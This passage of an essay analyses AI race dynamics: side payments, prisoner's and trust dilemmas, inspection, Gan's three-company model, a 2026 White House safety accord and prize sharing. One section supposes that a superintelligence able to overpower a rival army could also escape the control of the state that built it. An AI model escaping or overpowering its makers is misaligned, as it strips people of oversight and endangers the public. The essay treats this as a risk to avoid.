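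### Why nobody makes these payments

The first obstacle is bluffing. A developer that secretly believes racing adds 20 points would sign without being paid, but it might collect up to 15 if it can appear unworried, so it has a reason to play down the danger in public. The developer that would pay has a reason to hide how worried it is. If both hold out for better terms, they keep racing.

The payment would also be enormous: between $40 billion and $150 billion, if 100 stands for a company worth $1 trillion. The rival could spend the money on chips. Paying in yearly instalments, each after an inspection, would help, but then the rival has to trust the payer to keep paying.

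With more than two developers, each one worried about catastrophe would prefer that another pay to stop a dangerous project. A newcomer might even start such a project in the hope of being paid to stop.

Companies also face a legal problem, because antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from paying each other not to compete. Gan thinks his model supports treating safety standards and limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim it proves that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. A secret payment to one rival would be much harder to defend than a published limit that applies to everyone.

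Governments would find it hard to justify sending billions to an adversary. They could instead offer trade concessions, a share of AI's benefits or advanced chips, though the chips would help the other side race if the agreement collapsed.

### Binding the unpersuaded

A law doesn't need the developers' consent. A government that correctly estimated the added risk at 20 points could impose the limit on both developers in any of the first three rows of the table, and in the last row if it counted outsiders' losses.

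A law can also bind everyone to a rule based on a mistake. If the government believes racing adds 20 points to the risk of catastrophe when it really adds 1, developers can't refuse the law as they could refuse a bad agreement. They may know their own systems better than officials do, which is Weil's argument for liability.

Many real proposals combine binding agreements with common rules. Developers that already want to hold back can ask a government to enforce a limit on every developer, including any that would have refused to sign an agreement. Much of what Amodei asked for in 2026 was of this kind.

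A national law can bind a company that sees little danger, but it cannot bind a foreign rival, because no government can make another state obey its laws. A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, so a state that sees little danger will stay out unless other states persuade it, pay it or put pressure on it.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

The two developers in the opening example face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by cheating even if it is certain that the other will keep its word. People often describe the AI race this way. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race.

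Which of the two applies can depend on where the danger comes from. In the opening example, each developer adds 10 points of risk. Suppose instead that one developer racing alone adds 16 points and a second adds only 4 more, with everything else unchanged. The table gives one developer's payoff compared with what it would get if both raced.

| What the developers do | Each racer adds 10 points | The first racer adds 16, the second 4 |
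|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 15 | 15 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 18 | 12 |
| It holds back, its rival races | −3 | −9 |
| Both race | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, a developer whose rival holds back gets 18 by racing and 15 by holding back, so it cheats. In the last column, it gets only 12 by racing, because it would create most of the danger by itself. It keeps its word if it trusts its rival to do the same, but otherwise it races, because holding back alone would give it −9.

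Hassabis and Amodei have said that they would support a pause if every competitor paused too. That doesn't show which dilemma they face, because in both dilemmas holding back together is better for the companies than racing together. To tell the two dilemmas apart, we would need to know whether the companies would keep to a pause that they could break unnoticed.

### The same assumptions, the opposite conclusion

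Katzke works at the research group Convergence Analysis and Futerman at the University of Oxford. They start from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, care most about survival and understand what is at stake. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions should oppose a race, but they don't defend the assumptions themselves.

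If an American project would give the United States a decisive advantage, China would have good reason to see it as a threat to its existence. China might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand the technology, but the case for racing assumes that they do. Secrecy could also prevent an attack, but it is probably impossible for a project that large. Rivals might also hold back if they believed that they could win the race themselves, but in that case an American victory is far from certain.

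A state that got past this danger would then have to control the AI it had built. An AI able to overpower a rival superpower's army could also overpower the army of the state that made it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but point out that the AI would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when it would be hardest to control. Even if the state kept control, the people in charge of the AI would have so much power at home that democratic checks might not survive. A race makes this worse by requiring haste and secrecy.

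This argument is a strong reply to people who want a race because superintelligence would be so powerful. It is weaker as a prediction of what states will do, because it assumes that they are well informed and so leaves out misperceived risk. Suppose that, in the last column of the table, one state thinks every risk is half its true size. It expects 5 from joint restraint and 10 from racing while the other side holds back, so it cheats. It would cheat if it put the total added risk anywhere below about 16 points, when the true figure is 20. One side can therefore be in a trust dilemma while the other believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

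Values have the same effect. If the state gained 12 instead of 8 by beating a rival that held back, racing alone would be worth 16 to it, and it would break the agreement. People who disagree about which dilemma applies are therefore partly disagreeing about how dangerous AI is and how much each side wants to win.

### What inspectors would have to do

In a trust dilemma, inspectors only have to reassure each side that the other is holding back. With the payoffs in the last column, a developer does best to hold back if it is more than 75 percent sure that its rival will too. Fast inspections lower that figure, because a developer that learns of cheating early can start racing again before it has lost much. If early warning cut its loss from 9 to 1, the figure would fall to 25 percent.

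In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that knows its rival is holding back still gains 3 by cheating, so cheating has to carry a penalty. The penalty must be more than 3 if inspectors always catch cheating, and more than 6 if they catch it half the time. A court could impose such a penalty on a company. Between states, the main penalty is that the other side starts racing again, which deters cheating only if it happens before the cheater has won.

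Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. They say inspection has historically succeeded under these conditions. But companies now lead the race, and they can use the same chips to serve customers and to build more capable models. An inspector could work out the number of chips in a data centre from its power supply and still not know what they were used for. To enforce a limit on research, inspectors would probably need access to the company's own records.

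### When one company slows down alone

Gan models three racing companies. At first, each puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, and they face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. To compare restraint by one company with an agreement among all three, he first holds one company at a lower share and works out how its two rivals respond. He then applies the same lower share to all three.

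| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if one company slows | Chance if all three do | Part of the full reduction that one company achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% (best for all three jointly) | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

The rivals slow down a little because one competitor is out of contention, which gives each of them about an even chance of winning the prize and so more to lose in a catastrophe. By Gan's formula, a rival will now accept another month of delay if it reduces the danger by at least about 7.5 percent, down from about 8.25 percent.

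Other companies won't always slow down when one does. In Gan's model, when one of three evenly matched companies slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize for leadership is worth more than three times a company's ordinary business. With four companies, the prize has to be worth more than eight times that business. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up.

A company that slows down alone makes everyone safer but lowers its own expected value. Under Gan's formulas, each company in the race expects about 0.48B after allowing for the risk of catastrophe and the delay, where B is again the value of a company's ordinary business. If one company slows to the 0.06 percent share, its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1 percent and its expected value falls to 0.38B, while each rival's rises to about 1B. If all three slow down, each expects about 1.6B.

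But a company can do better still by breaking the agreement. If one company went up to 5 percent while the other two kept to 0.06 percent, it would expect about 2.7B, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 6 to 19 percent. The companies in Gan's model are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and a pledge to slow down wouldn't last without enforcement. This result depends partly on companies choosing their research shares only once. If they can respond to each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint can last without a court to enforce it.

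### The White House accord

The nearest thing to an industry-wide agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The document is two pages long, including a page for signatures. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title doesn't limit the accord to machines far cleverer than people (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety).

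The accord asks each company for four layers of checks:

- Internal controls should monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team should make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls.
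- An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to Gan, the text sets no penalties and does not address how fast companies develop AI. It acknowledges that governments might later turn the four steps into law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that he also planned to name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the whole enterprise. A company that ignored the accord might lose the president's goodwill and some of its reputation, but it wouldn't owe a fine. Amodei was more guarded at the signing, telling reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them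 was "still under discussion".

### Would the accord slow the race?

Gan concludes that it wouldn't. Each company can still choose how much research it does, and it gains as much as before by getting ahead. So in his model, the companies still put half their computing power into capability research.

The audits could still make development safer by pushing companies to do more safety research. In Gan's model, companies start with 5 percent of their computing power in safety research. If all of them had to raise this to 10 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 67.5 percent. At 25 percent, it would fall to 53.6 percent. The benefit is limited because companies that feel safer go faster. They would raise capability research to 59 percent of their computing power under the 10 percent requirement and to 75 percent under the 25 percent requirement. With both the 25 percent requirement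 and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent.

Gan's figure for the second case probably exaggerates how much companies would speed up, because his model leaves out what they earn from customers. A company that put 25 percent of its computing power into safety and 75 percent into capability research would have none left to serve customers, so stricter safety requirements might reduce the danger more than Gan calculates.

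A more basic limitation is that Gan's companies already know the risk, so an audit can't correct their beliefs about it. If they instead raced because they believed the hazard was a tenth of its true size, with little competition between them, audits that corrected this belief would lead them to slow down voluntarily. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to roughly 12 or 13 percent. The accord could then reduce the risk nearly as much as a common rule, without limiting anyone's speed.

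That is the best case for the accord, but it relies heavily on the auditors, whose job is to assess whether a company's controls work, not how likely its next model is to cause a catastrophe. A company could pass every audit and still be badly wrong about the danger. The board committee might be more cautious than the chief executive, but its members have no special reason to take harm to the public into account.

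Zuckerberg made a more modest case for the accord. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes him as describing it as a start that the whole industry could agree on, not "the only thing that we will ever do". Competitors may well have to begin with an agreement that requires little of them. The accord could also make a stricter agreement easier to enforce later, since auditors who already have access to a company could check how it uses its chips. But the accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so its six signatures don't show that they would sign an agreement that did.

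A law requiring the four steps would not remove the reason to race. The planned meetings on standards could in principle produce a limit on speed, although Gan notes that even these meetings might raise antitrust concerns.

### Sharing the prize

Developers could also agree to make winning less valuable, without limiting their speed. In Gan's model, the three companies compete for a prize worth 3B. Suppose they agree in advance that the winner will keep half and all three will share the other half equally. Each company is then sure of 0.5B, and only 1.5B depends on who wins. Companies would cut capability research from 50 to about 8 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. If they shared the whole prize equally, the contest effect would disappear and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 percent.

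Sharing the winner's profits with rivals discourages racing more than donating them to charity. Bova and colleagues studied a windfall clause, under which developers promise to donate much of any enormous profit to good causes. In Gan's model, a company will delay another month only if the danger is falling by at least 8.25 percent a month. Donating half the prize would lower that threshold to 5.75 percent. Sharing that half with the other companies instead would lower it to 4.5 percent, because a losing company would then have more to lose in a catastrophe.

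Prize sharing needs less intrusive inspection than a limit on research, because it is easier to check a company's profits than what every chip is doing. But the winner has to share its profits after it has won. If AI makes the winner powerful enough to ignore the courts, the other companies can't rely on its promise to share.

A leader may also refuse to share. In Gan's model, a company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of the prize, so if there is no catastrophe it expects 2.65B in the race and 2B from equal sharing. If it knows that sharing would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, it compares 0.66B with 1.76B and agrees. If it thinks the hazard is a tenth of its true size, it believes that sharing would cut the chance only from 13 to about 1 percent. It then compares about 2.3B with just under 2B and refuses. (Counting the cost of delay would make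 sharing somewhat less attractive in both cases.)

Money also can't replace everything that developers hope to win. Owning a third of a rival's AI profits wouldn't make a government feel safer if it fears domination by that rival, or reassure a founder who races because he distrusts what a competitor would do with so much power. Both would want some control over the AI, such as a veto over how the winner uses it, and they would need to agree on that with their rivals before anyone had won.
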